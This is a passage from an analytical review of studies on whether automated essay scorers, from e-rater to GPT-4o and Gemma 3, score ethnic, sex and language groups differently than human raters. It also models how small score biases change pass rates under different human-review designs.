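Only the figure for China is outside the usual subgroup limit of 0.10. The figure for African Americans is just inside it, and the gap between white and African American averages grew only from 0.47 to 0.51 points when e-rater replaced the human rater. The researchers also found no difference between men and women large enough to raise a formal concern.

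The SMDs for China depend partly on the standard deviation used as the divisor. Both Bridgeman and colleagues and the later analysis found a difference of 0.45 points. Dividing that by 0.75, the standard deviation of white test takers' human scores, gives an SMD of 0.60, while dividing it by 0.58, the standard deviation of human scores for China, gives 0.78.

To look for causes, the researchers picked essays on which e-rater and the human rater disagreed most, written by African American test takers and test takers from China and Taiwan. Five expert raters rescored 403 of them (313 argument essays and 90 issue essays). The review could suggest why the scores differed, but not how often each cause occurred, because the researchers had deliberately chosen extreme cases.

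The same selection probably explains some widely quoted figures. In 2019 the news site Vice reported that e-rater had scored test takers from mainland China 1.3 points too high and African Americans 0.81 points too low. Across all essays, the differences were about 0.45 points for test takers from China on issue essays and 0.2 points for African Americans on argument essays. Vice's figures are three or four times as large, which is plausible for essays selected for extreme disagreement, but they would overstate the difference for a typical member of either group.

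### Causes of the differences in a feature-based engine

The expert review suggested that e-rater gave too much credit for length, took off too little for language errors and sometimes undervalued content. The essays from China fit the first two explanations because they were longer than average and had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, but e-rater also gave them higher marks for organization and vocabulary. Its organization score counted parts such as main points and supporting ideas, so a longer essay could easily earn more.

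Each feature's contribution to the machine–human difference for group $g$ is roughly

$$(b_k-c_k)(\bar{x}_{gk}-\bar{x}_k).$$

$b_k$ is the number of points the engine adds for each unit of feature $k$, and $c_k$ is the number that human raters in effect add for that group. The second bracket is the group's average on the feature minus the overall average. Suppose one group's essays are half a standard deviation longer than average. If the engine adds 0.4 points per standard deviation of length and raters add 0.2, the engine overscores the group by 0.1 points because of length. If the group's essays also have half a standard deviation more errors than average, and the engine deducts 0.1 points per standard deviation of errors while raters deduct 0.3, the total overscoring rises to 0.2 points.

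A weight fitted correctly across all test takers can still be wrong for one group. Essay length, for example, predicts human scores well overall, partly because longer essays usually contain more ideas. If a group's essays are longer because they include memorized passages, the engine gives them too much credit for length, since the extra text adds no ideas.

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that this happened in mainland China, where coaching schools encouraged students to memorize long, grammatically correct passages that fit many topics. Human raters mark down such text when it is off topic. Two findings support this explanation. Taiwan shares a language with mainland China but showed almost no difference, and the overscoring was smaller on argument essays, which respond to a specific text and leave less room for general passages. ETS developed software to detect essays that closely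 resembled other test takers' essays.

Memorization in mainland coaching schools is probably not the whole explanation. FutureEd describes a study in which e-rater also inflated the scores of test takers from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Many English learners may write well-organized essays with frequent errors, which human raters and e-rater score differently. According to Ramineni and Williamson, human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features.

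Suppose an engine scores essays by averaging marks out of 6 for organization, vocabulary and grammatical accuracy. It gives a 4 to an essay with marks of 5, 5 and 2, but a human rater who gives no more than 3 to essays with frequent serious errors would give it a 3. Both would give a 4 to an essay with marks of 4, 4 and 4. If most training essays have similar marks for all three qualities, the engine can agree well with raters overall and still overscore almost everyone whose organization is much better than their grammar.

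The reason e-rater underscored African American argument essays is less clear. Imprecise measurement of writing skill would have had the opposite effect, because it tends to pull the scores of low-scoring groups up towards the average. The engine may have undervalued the essays' content. A short essay that identifies the main flaw in an argument may earn a good score from a human rater but have few of the features that raise the engine's score. Testing this would require experts to score a random sample of African American essays and a sample from other groups.

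The human scores may also be part of the problem. Ramineni and Williamson examined whether the differences came from flaws in e-rater, human scoring or both, and found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced the raters. Raters who follow a rule that limits an essay's score for errors may be interpreting the rubric fairly, or they may be giving grammar more weight than a test of analytical writing should.

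### Two studies that found little difference

In *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA*, Guo (2009) examined IntelliMetric, the engine that scored GMAT essays alongside a human rater. A British test taker had asked whether it penalized writing that was not in American English. From 104,332 people who took the test in 2006, Guo drew a random sample of 300 from each of six groups and matched each person with someone from a comparison group on ten characteristics, including human essay score, verbal and quantitative scores, age and undergraduate subject. IntelliMetric's scores did not differ significantly between any of the six groups and its comparison group, and Guo concluded that the engine was fair to all six.

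Small differences in human scores remained after matching. The next table shows the differences in machine scores minus these human-score differences, in points on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Group and comparison group | Difference in human scores | Difference in machine scores | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other English and US English | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Second-language and native speakers | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
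| Women and men | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| African American and white | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latino and white | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Asian American and white | +0.01 | about +0.10 | about +0.09 |

(Guo's text gives the Asian American difference in machine scores as 0.01, but the averages in his table are 5.1 and 5.0. The reported p-value of 0.1 also fits a difference near 0.10 much better.)

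If machine and human scores correlate at 0.8, chance could produce net differences of up to about 0.09 points in either direction, so none of these differences is clear evidence of bias. But the study contradicts the e-rater results less than its conclusion suggests. Guo chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.2 points, which is more than twice the usual subgroup limit given these standard deviations. The net difference for African American test takers equals an SMD of about −0.08, close to e-rater's −0.09 on issue essays.

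Two other choices made a large difference harder to find. Guo left out essays on which IntelliMetric and the human rater differed by more than one point, because another human had settled those scores, but an engine's errors are largest on those essays. He also put all second-language speakers in one group. Pooling the five countries in the e-rater table would have reduced the 0.45-point difference for China to 0.17 points, and adding speakers of Arabic or Spanish might have reduced it further. Guo assumed that the human scores were unbiased, so the study could not detect a bias that IntelliMetric shared with the raters.

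The earlier study, Klein's *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores* (2008), covered 1,359 students at 14 US colleges. ETS engines scored GRE essays by 590 of them and a longer task by 323, who used several documents to write a memo about a skating accident. Klein compared white and Asian students with all other students. On the GRE essays, with scores converted to the scale of the SAT admission test, the gap between the two groups was 122 points when scored by hand and 105 when scored by machine. On the memo, it was 2.61 points by hand and 2.19 by machine. Both gaps were about a tenth of a standard deviation smaller with machine scoring.

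A narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the machine was fairer. Klein gave the hand and machine scores for the GRE essays the same average and spread. If the engine has no fault specific to any group, the expected ratio of the gaps is then

$$\frac{\text{machine gap}}{\text{human gap}} = \frac{\text{correlation of machine and human scores}}{\text{correlation of two human scores}}.$$

On the GRE essays, two readers' scores correlated at 0.84 for issue essays and 0.86 for argument essays, while machine and human scores correlated at 0.73 and 0.67. Based on those correlations, the expected gap between groups was 13 to 22 per cent smaller in machine scores than in human scores. The actual gap was 14 per cent smaller, so the engine's lower accuracy could account for all of the narrowing.

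Klein's grouping would also have hidden the differences that e-rater showed later. African Americans made up only a tenth of his students, and he combined them with Hispanic and other students. The students attended US colleges and were paid to take part, so they had little reason to memorize passages for the test. Klein cautioned that the results might not hold for admission tests, where people have an incentive to exploit the scoring engine.

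Klein found that machine scoring had no effect on the gap between men and women, though his averages show a small shift towards women. Women's GRE essay scores were 10 points higher by machine than by hand, while men's were 3 points lower. The net change of 13 points is about 0.08 standard deviations, similar to the shift in Guo's study, and both shifts could be due to chance. If the shift is real, credit for length is a plausible cause. In the 2011 NAEP writing test, 31 per cent of eighth-grade girls and 13 per cent of boys pressed more than 3,000 keys, according to the Nation's Report Card. Students who typed more tended to score higher, although NAEP raters did not use length as a criterion.

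## Differences by ethnicity and sex in scores from neural networks and language models

Neural networks and general language models have no list of weights like e-rater's, so researchers have to infer the cause of a group difference from the scores. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on how researchers compare the groups.

### XLNet on the PERSUADE essays

Kwako and Ormerod trained XLNet, a 2019 network that can process longer texts than BERT, on 12,422 PERSUADE essays. They used another 3,106 to choose the settings and 10,356 to test the model. XLNet's scores matched the human raters' scores on 67 per cent of the test essays, with a QWK of 0.864. Its average score was within 0.01 standard deviations of the human average overall, but the gap was 0.22 on a prompt about driverless cars and 0.16 on one about compulsory extracurricular activities.

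To compare two groups, Kwako and Ormerod weighted the essays so that both groups had the same distribution of human scores. With this weighting, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. It scored girls higher on all 14 prompts with results by sex. The difference between Black and white students ranged from −0.29 on a prompt about summer projects to +0.03 on two others. None of the differences on individual prompts was statistically significant.

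Because human scores contain chance error, even a perfect engine would show a false difference after matching. It equals $(1-r)$ times the gap between the groups' human averages, where $r$ is the reliability of the human scores. In PERSUADE, white students averaged 3.42 and Black students 3.12. XLNet's exact agreement and QWK together imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the gap is about 0.27 standard deviations. Two raters' scores had a QWK of 0.745. If the final human score is only as reliable as one rater's, the false difference is

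$$(1-0.745)\times(-0.27) \approx -0.07,$$

which equals the whole published difference. If the final score is as reliable as the average of two independent ratings, $r$ is about 0.85 and the false difference is −0.04.

The second figure is probably closer. An engine's correlation with human scores cannot exceed the square root of those scores' reliability, and the square root of 0.745 is 0.863. XLNet's QWK is 0.864, just above that limit, so the final scores are probably more reliable than a single rater's. Rater error would then account for more than half of the 0.07.

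The same calculation works for the other groups. The published and predicted differences are in standard deviations.

| Groups compared | Gap in human averages, points | Published difference | Perfect engine, $r$ = 0.85 | Perfect engine, $r$ = 0.745 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Black and white | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Latino and white | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
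| Asian and white | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Disadvantaged and other students | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| English learners and other students | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Students with and without disabilities | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

The predictions are rough because the human averages cover the whole collection, not just the test essays, but six of the seven published differences are close to what a perfect engine would produce. Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet magnified existing gaps, but their results are weak evidence of a fault specific to how it scores Black students or boys. Unmatched average human and machine scores for each group would be better evidence.

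Asian students are the exception, because rater error cannot explain why XLNet scored them higher. Their essays were the longest, averaging 504 words, compared with 427 for white students, so XLNet may have given too much credit for length. But disadvantaged students wrote 79 fewer words than other students, and XLNet did not clearly penalize them beyond the effect of rater error.

### Group information in the scoring model

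Kwako and Ormerod also tested how well XLNet could identify a writer's group. They measured success with kappa, which is 0 for guesses no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. If half the writers are girls, a kappa of 0.20 means 60 per cent of the guesses about sex are right.

They first trained separate copies of XLNet to predict each trait from the essay. For sex, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.32, excluding a prompt with only seven test essays. They then predicted the same traits from the internal state of the scoring model, without retraining it, and kappa for sex ranged from 0.06 to 0.28. Predicting sex from essay length alone gave a kappa of 0.058, and adding word length, the number of sentences and a readability formula raised it to 0.106. On most prompts, the scoring model's internal state predicted the writer's sex better than these simple measures did.

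English learners on the distance-learning prompt were much easier to identify, with a kappa of 0.77 from the text and 0.75 from the scoring model. On that prompt, XLNet also scored them 0.28 standard deviations below other students with the same human scores. The two results may have a common cause. English learners write weaker essays on average, so a scoring model that encoded only writing quality would still partly separate them from other students. Kwako and Ormerod did not remove the group information and rescore the essays, so they could not tell whether it affected the scores.

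### Nine models on the same essays

Finding out whether group differences come from the type of model requires comparing more than one type. In *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared feature-based, neural and hybrid scorers of young students' writing. The biases they found by sex, race and socioeconomic status differed between types of scorer.

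*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* made a larger comparison, with nine models and 12 PERSUADE prompts. Five models were trained on essays from the same prompt they scored. The other four were trained only on essays from other prompts, which is necessary when an agency introduces a new question without scored examples. The next table gives each model's average QWK and the number of prompts on which sex or ethnicity explained a statistically significant share of its errors. The errors are signed, and the groups are not matched on human scores.

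| Model | Training essays | Average QWK | Prompts flagged for sex | Prompts flagged for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first three layers | Same prompt | 0.811 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT, a neural network | Same prompt | 0.789 | 0 | 0 |
| R²BERT, another version of BERT | Same prompt | 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature model, general features | Other prompts | 0.744 | 0 | 0 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM, a neural network | Same prompt | 0.739 | 2 | 6 |
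| Feature model, all features | Same prompt | 0.733 | 0 | 1 |
| PAES, a neural network | Other prompts | 0.680 | 0 | 0 |
| RankSVM, a feature model that ranks essays | Other prompts | 0.579 | 0 | 3 |
| TDNN, a two-stage neural network | Other prompts | 0.450 | 1 | 4 |

The four most accurate models had no flagged differences, and the two least accurate had several. One likely reason is that inaccurate models pull scores towards the middle. The results for SKIPFLOW-LSTM fit this explanation, because its differences by ethnicity were no longer significant on any prompt when the researchers compared students with the same human score. However, accuracy does not fully explain the pattern, since PAES had no flagged differences despite its modest QWK.

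The results for new prompts are useful for an agency that has no scored essays yet. The feature model that used only general features, such as grammatical errors and readability, lost little accuracy and had no flagged differences by sex or ethnicity on the unmatched measure. But when the researchers matched students on human scores, the model had significant differences by sex on four prompts. Across all nine models, the unmatched measure flagged differences by economic status most often, in 21 of 108 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 14 for ethnicity and three for sex.

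A zero in the table does not rule out a difference as small as XLNet's. A difference of 0.07 standard deviations would explain only about 0.3 per cent of the variance in a typical model's errors, and the smallest share flagged for ethnicity was 1.2 per cent. The study also compared white students with all other students combined, so XLNet's positive difference for Asian students would disappear because Black and Latino students are far more numerous.

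### GPT-4o and a compressed scale

In 2024 Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays using the human raters' scoring guide but no example essays, an approach known as zero-shot scoring. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o had information about the students' ethnicity. Johnson and Zhang also published a journal article on the approach, *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024).

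According to The Hechinger Report, which saw a June 2024 draft of the analysis, human raters gave the essays an average score of 3.7 and GPT-4o gave them 2.8. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a gap of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang wrote that this "doesn't seem fair" but did not know the cause.

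The journalist who reported the results wondered if high achievement was part of the explanation. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection, and GPT-4o rarely gave high scores. Human raters gave a 6 to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to three. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had scored 5.

If GPT-4o's score rises by $k$ points for each extra point of true score, its average score for an essay with true score $T$ is

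$$M = 2.8 + k(T-3.7).$$

A $k$ below 1 compresses the scale. With $k$ at two thirds, an essay with a true score of 2 would lose 0.3 points, one with a true score of 4 would lose 1.0, and one with a true score of 6 would lose 1.7. The formula does not use ethnicity, so equally strong writers would lose the same number of points whatever their group. But a group with an average true score of 4.3 would receive an average of 3.2, the same as Asian American students did.

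To test this explanation, an analyst would calculate how far Asian American students' machine average is from the value the formula predicts:

$$(3.2-2.8)-k(4.3-3.7) = 0.4-0.6k.$$

Without compression, $k$ is 1 and the extra penalty is 0.2 points. If $k$ is two thirds, the penalty disappears, and if $k$ is 0.5, GPT-4o would have favoured Asian American students by 0.1 points. These values are approximate because the averages are rounded. The analyst should estimate $k$ within groups and correct it for rater error, because uncorrected error could hide a real penalty. A curve may fit better than a straight line because GPT-4o almost never used the top of the scale.

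A second test would be to run GPT-4o again with example essays or an instruction to use the full scale. If the extra loss for Asian American students shrank as the scores spread out, score compression would be the likely cause.

The similar losses for Black and white students fit this explanation less well. Across PERSUADE, Black students' average human score is 0.3 points below white students'. If the gap was similar in these 13,121 essays, compression with $k$ at two thirds would make Black students lose about 0.1 points less than white students, but both groups lost about 0.9. Rounding could hide a difference that small, but GPT-4o may also have compressed the scale and scored Black students' essays slightly more harshly.

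Some other scorers have given Asian students relatively high scores. XLNet scored them slightly above white students with the same human scores, and e-rater overscored test takers from mainland China. According to The Hechinger Report, a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition gave Asian Americans higher scores than human raters did on a reading test. Because results vary among scorers, machines probably do not penalize Asian writers in general.

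### A second test of GPT-4o

When Burleigh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the roughly 5,200 unpublished ASAP 2.0 essays, they gave it more guidance, including an example essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive that score. GPT-4o still gave more 3s and 4s than human raters did and gave no 6s, though only 0.61 per cent of essays in the collection have that score. The extra loss of points for Asian students did not recur. Asian and Pacific Islander students were one of only two groups whose average GPT-4o score did not differ significantly from their average human score.

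The study mainly reports gaps in GPT-4o's own scores. Asian and Pacific Islander students scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than Black students, and the gap between girls and boys was 0.08 standard deviations. These gaps cannot show bias relative to human scores. They also cannot show whether GPT-4o compresses differences between students, because if a scorer shrinks every difference by a third, the gap in points and the standard deviation both fall by a third and the standardized gap stays the same.

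Burleigh and colleagues compared average human and machine scores within each group and concluded that bias was minimal because every effect was small or negligible. However, they set the threshold for practical importance at 0.5 standard deviations, five times the usual subgroup limit for scoring engines, so a machine–human difference of 0.3 would have counted as small.

The instructions given to a language model can considerably change the average score it assigns. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tested open models on the published ASAP 2.0 essays. With only a description of the scale, Llama 3.1 70B rated essays 0.39 points lower on average than human raters did, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rated them 1.47 points lower. With the full rubric, the differences fell to 0.05 and 0.68. A group difference measured with one set of instructions may therefore not hold with another.

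### A similar effect in short answers

Compression disadvantages high-scoring groups but can help low-scoring ones. *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025) found this in German students' answers to reading questions from PISA 2015, an international school test. The most accurate scorer in the study used text measurements from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It showed no discernible difference by sex, but gave a small, statistically significant advantage to students who mainly spoke a foreign language at home.

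The scorer was worse at recognizing wrong answers than right ones, so groups with more wrong answers gained more undeserved credit. For example, if a scorer accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones, a group with 80 per cent right answers receives credit for 79 per cent, while a group with 50 per cent right answers receives credit for 55 per cent. The second group gains six percentage points relative to the first, even though the scorer's error rates for right and wrong answers are the same in both groups.

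Andersen and colleagues found that differences also varied with the difficulty of the question and the diversity of students' wording. An agency therefore needs to check each question separately, because a group's advantage on one can offset its disadvantage on another in the overall average. The answers were short and tested reading, so the differences may not be the same size for essays.

### When unbalanced training data matters

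An engine may score small groups badly because they contribute few training essays. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, using answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. About 15 per cent of the students were English learners. For each question, they trained BERT on four sets of answers of equal size: only English learners, only other students, equal numbers of both, and a mix in the real proportions.

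All four sets had to be the same size, so the number of English learners who answered a question limited the amount of training data. The next table shows the median gap between the average scores (from 0 to 2) of other students and English learners, by the number of English learners who answered the question.

| Source of scores | About 30,000 English learners | About 1,000 | About 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
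| Human raters | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| BERT, real proportions | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT, equal numbers | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| BERT, only English learners | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| BERT, only other students | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

With the most training data, the mix of English learners and other students made almost no difference. With about 200 English learners, training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the score gap between them significantly compared with human scores, while training on the real proportions did not. Training only on English learners narrowed the gap most, but that model's median accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the model trained on the real proportions. The narrower gap was not clearly fairer, because a model that gave nearly everyone the same score would also produce a small gap.

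Guo and colleagues conclude that scoring was free of bias on questions with at least 1,000 English learners. The evidence for the middle column is thin because it covers only five questions. With five pairs, the test they used for the gaps cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference, however large. The medians are more informative, and for the real mix they are close to the human figure.

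An imbalanced training set can harm a small group when human scores depend on different features of the writing in different groups and the set has too few of the small group's essays for the model to learn the difference. The number of essays can matter more than the group's share. If English learners wrote 15 per cent of the training answers, they would supply about 4,500 of 30,000 but only 30 of 200. Collecting more answers from them is safer than balancing the set by discarding other students' answers, because discarding answers leaves the model with less training data. Models may also need more data for essays than for these science answers, because essays are longer and their scores depend more on language.

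### First language and TOEFL essays

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, the balance of the training data did not explain the differences between language groups. The 2026 study fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on 480 essays from two prompts and tested it on 12,100 TOEFL essays from eight other prompts. Speakers of each of 11 languages wrote 1,100 of the test essays. The public TOEFL collection gives each essay only a low, medium or high band, and Gemma assigned the right band to 78 per cent of the essays.

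The next table gives the percentage of each group's essays that human raters placed in the high band. The offset is how far, in standard deviations, Gemma's scores for the group were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | In high band | Offset | Training essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 26 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 13 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 23 |
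| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 56 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 50 |

Korean and Spanish speakers supplied similar numbers of training essays but had offsets in opposite directions, and Chinese speakers supplied the most but still had a negative offset. The offsets affected which essays were placed in the high band. Gemma placed 86 per cent of the German speakers' essays that human raters had put in that band there too, but only 52 per cent of the Japanese speakers'.

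The offsets follow the groups' human results even more closely than they follow the division between European and East Asian languages that the study stresses. The rank correlation between the offsets and the human results is about 0.96, and Hindi speakers, who are not in the European group, have one of the largest positive offsets. Real differences within the bands would produce this pattern. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group that does well overall will tend to have more of its medium essays near the top of that range.

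In the medium band, Gemma scored essays by speakers of the four European languages 0.33 points higher than those by speakers of the three East Asian languages. In the high band, the difference was 0.30. If human scores in each region follow a bell curve that matches the percentages in each band, the European essays would really be better by roughly 0.09 points in the medium band and 0.13 in the high band. Rater error adds to these differences, and if the human scores had a reliability of 0.8, a perfect scorer would show differences of about 0.17 and 0.20. On these assumptions, at least half of the difference in Gemma's scores would not be bias, but the rest would still need another explanation.

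An earlier experiment by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which the TOEFL study summarizes, suggests another cause. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection, by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model overscored all four groups, German speakers most (SMD +0.29). They did not match writers within bands, so coarse bands cannot have created that result in the same way. Compression would have lowered German speakers' scores, because they are a high-scoring group. Both models may therefore give too much credit to something common in German speakers' English.

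### Results for newer models

The large comparisons by ethnicity described here all used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are not a guide to the language models that schools use in late 2026. More recent papers do not always use newer models. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, and Badola and colleagues generated their essays with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Successive versions from one company can also score differently. The Hechinger Report mentions a study in which GPT-3.5's scores were too high as often as too low, while GPT-4o scored almost a point too low in the ETS test.

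Comparisons of large groups are also scarce in research on second-language tests. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a systematic review, found nine studies with subgroup analyses, only two of which compared demographic categories. The median group had 34 people. If machine and human scores correlate at 0.8, the average difference between them across 34 essays has a margin of error of about 0.21 standard deviations, twice the usual limit for subgroup differences. Anyone who wants to use a newer model can run a larger test on labelled essays, preferably unpublished ones.

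The figures in the next table are directly comparable only where the last column is the same.

| Scorer | Data | Group | Difference | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 10,356 PERSUADE essays | Girls relative to boys | +0.06 SD | Same human score |
| XLNet | 10,356 PERSUADE essays | Black relative to white students | −0.07 SD | Same human score |
| BERT, first three layers | 20,626 PERSUADE essays | Sex; white and other students | No significant difference on 12 prompts | Signed errors, unmatched |
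| GPT-4o, no examples | 13,121 PERSUADE essays | Asian American relative to white, Black and Hispanic students | About −0.2 points | Machine–human difference |
| GPT-4o, with examples | About 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays | Black relative to Asian and Pacific Islander students | −0.71 SD | Machine scores only |
| RoBERTa-based scorer | German PISA reading answers | Foreign language at home | Small advantage | Machine and human scores |
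| BERT, real training mix | California science answers, about 200 English learners per question | English learners and other students | Median gap 0.47 points; human gap 0.49 | Machine and human score gaps |
| Gemma 3 | 12,100 TOEFL essays | German speakers; Korean speakers | +0.55 SD; −0.34 SD | Same human band |

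## How a small score difference changes high-stakes decisions

Even a machine–human difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the usual limit for subgroups, can change the outcome for a student near a cut score, the lowest score that earns a pass, a place or another favourable decision. A student who falls just below the cut loses the whole benefit.

### Pass rates and the position of the cut

Suppose scores in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Group A averages 0, group B averages −0.5, and the cut score is −0.5. The share of group $g$ that passes is

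$$P_g = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_g-c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's average, $c$ is the cut score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. With human scoring, 69.1 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B pass.

An engine then replaces the human raters, scoring group A correctly but everyone in group B 0.10 standard deviations too low. Group B's pass rate falls to 46.0 per cent, or about 4,000 fewer passes per 100,000 group B students. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's falls from 0.72 to 0.67. If the engine instead scored one in ten group B essays a full standard deviation too low and the rest correctly, the average difference would be the same, but group B would lose about 3,400 passes per 100,000 students.

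A score difference of 0.10 causes fewer students to fail when the passing score is far from the group's average, because fewer students score close enough to the passing score for the difference to change their result.

| Cut score | Group B passes, human | Group B passes, machine | Passes lost per 100,000 | Ratio to group A, human | Ratio to group A, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 97.7% | 97.1% | about 600 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
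| −0.5 | 50.0% | 46.0% | about 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| +1.5 | 2.3% | 1.8% | about 500 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The last row resembles a selective prize or scholarship. Only about 500 students lose out, but they are more than a fifth of the group B students who would have succeeded. The drop in percentage points alone does not show that proportion.

The effect also shrinks when the essay is a small part of the total score. For a small difference $\delta$, in standard deviations of the essay score, the pass rate falls by roughly

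$$\phi(z)\,\delta\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at the cut. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and total scores have one of 10, underscoring by 0.10 takes 0.2 points off the essay but moves the total by only 0.02 standard deviations. Group B's pass rate then falls from 50 to 49.2 per cent, or about 800 passes per 100,000.

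Pass rates can also change when the averages stay the same. Suppose the engine gives each group the correct average but a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. Group B still passes at 50 per cent because its average is at the cut, but group A's pass rate rises from 69.1 to 73.4 per cent. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's falls to 0.68, nearly as far as before, although the SMD is zero for both groups. A testing agency that uses a cut score therefore needs to compare pass rates as well as averages.

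### One essay under four scoring designs

Suppose an essay has a true score of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, on a test where 4 passes and 3.5 fails. Human raters make chance errors, so each has a 60 per cent chance of giving the essay a 4, a 20 per cent chance of a 3 and a 20 per cent chance of a 5. The engine gives it a 3, which is one point too low.

If the machine scores alone, the writer gets a 3 and fails. Massachusetts comes close to this in grades 3 to 8, where the machine gives the first score and human raters also read 10 per cent of the essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025).

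A second design averages the machine score with one human score. If the machine gives an essay a 3 and the rater gives it a 4, the average is 3.5, which still fails. The writer passes only if the rater is generous enough to give at least a 5. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for counting the machine score toward GRE writing scores.

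In 2014, the GRE used e-rater only for a check score, which Monaghan and Bridgeman (2014) describe as quality control on the human raters. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, the first rater's score is final if e-rater's score is less than half a point away. Otherwise, a second rater reads the essay, and the writer receives the average of the two human scores. Here a rater who gives a 4 differs from the engine by a full point, so a second rater reads the essay, and the writer passes if that rater also gives at least a 4.

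In the fourth design, which Texas uses, the machine scores every essay and human raters rescore some of them. The human score replaces the machine's. If the essay is rescored, it has an 80 per cent chance of a 4 or better; otherwise it keeps its 3. The last row of the table assumes that humans rescore 28 per cent of essays, as in Texas in spring 2024, and that selection is unrelated to the machine's mistake.

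| Design | Chance of passing if the engine gives 4 | Chance of passing if the engine gives 3 | Human readings per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100% | 0% | None |
| Machine averaged with one human | 80% | 20% | 1 |
| Machine as check score | 84% | 68% | 1, or 2 after a disagreement |
| Human review of selected essays | 94% | 22% | 0.28 on average |

Using the machine's score only as a check, without averaging it into the final score, protects this writer best, but not completely. When the engine gives a 3, a rater's score of 3 stands, while the correct score of 4 triggers a second reading that may lower it. An engine that consistently scores a group too low therefore leaves in place the low scores that raters give that group by chance, and sends its correct scores for another reading. For essays that deserve a 4 but get a 3 from the engine, the average final score falls from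 4.0 to 3.9, a tenth of the engine's error.

ETS tested this design with a flawed engine. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the scoring model to simulate training it on a less able group of test takers. The need for extra human scoring to settle disagreements (adjudication) rose by 5 to 8 per cent, and agreement with all-human scoring also rose.

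The example suggests an explanation for the odd second result. A fair engine sends 40 per cent of essays like this one to a second rater, and the underscoring engine sends 80 per cent. The more essays two people read, the more closely the results resemble those of a system in which two people read everything. Such a system would pass this essay 72 per cent of the time, which is closer to the underscoring engine's 68 per cent than to the fair engine's 84. The study is good evidence that a check score limits the damage from a badly trained engine, though with more human reading. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because agreement across all test takers can improve even while one group's borderline scores are challenged more often than another's.

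Using e-rater only to check human scores made a large practical difference for GRE test takers in China, whose issue essays it overscored by an average of 0.45 points. If a graduate programme had required 3.5 on that essay and scores were normally distributed, about 18 per cent of those test takers would have met the requirement with the human score, compared with about 44 per cent with e-rater's score alone.

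States rarely choose this design because human scoring is expensive. The design requires at least one human rater for every essay, while Texas pays raters for about a quarter of its responses. The Austin Chronicle reports that the Texas Education Agency hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023 and put the net saving at about $9.8 million.

### Review triggered by low confidence

Texas sends essays to human raters when its scoring engine has low confidence that its score would match a human's. The Texas Education Agency says these essays are often on the border between two scores.

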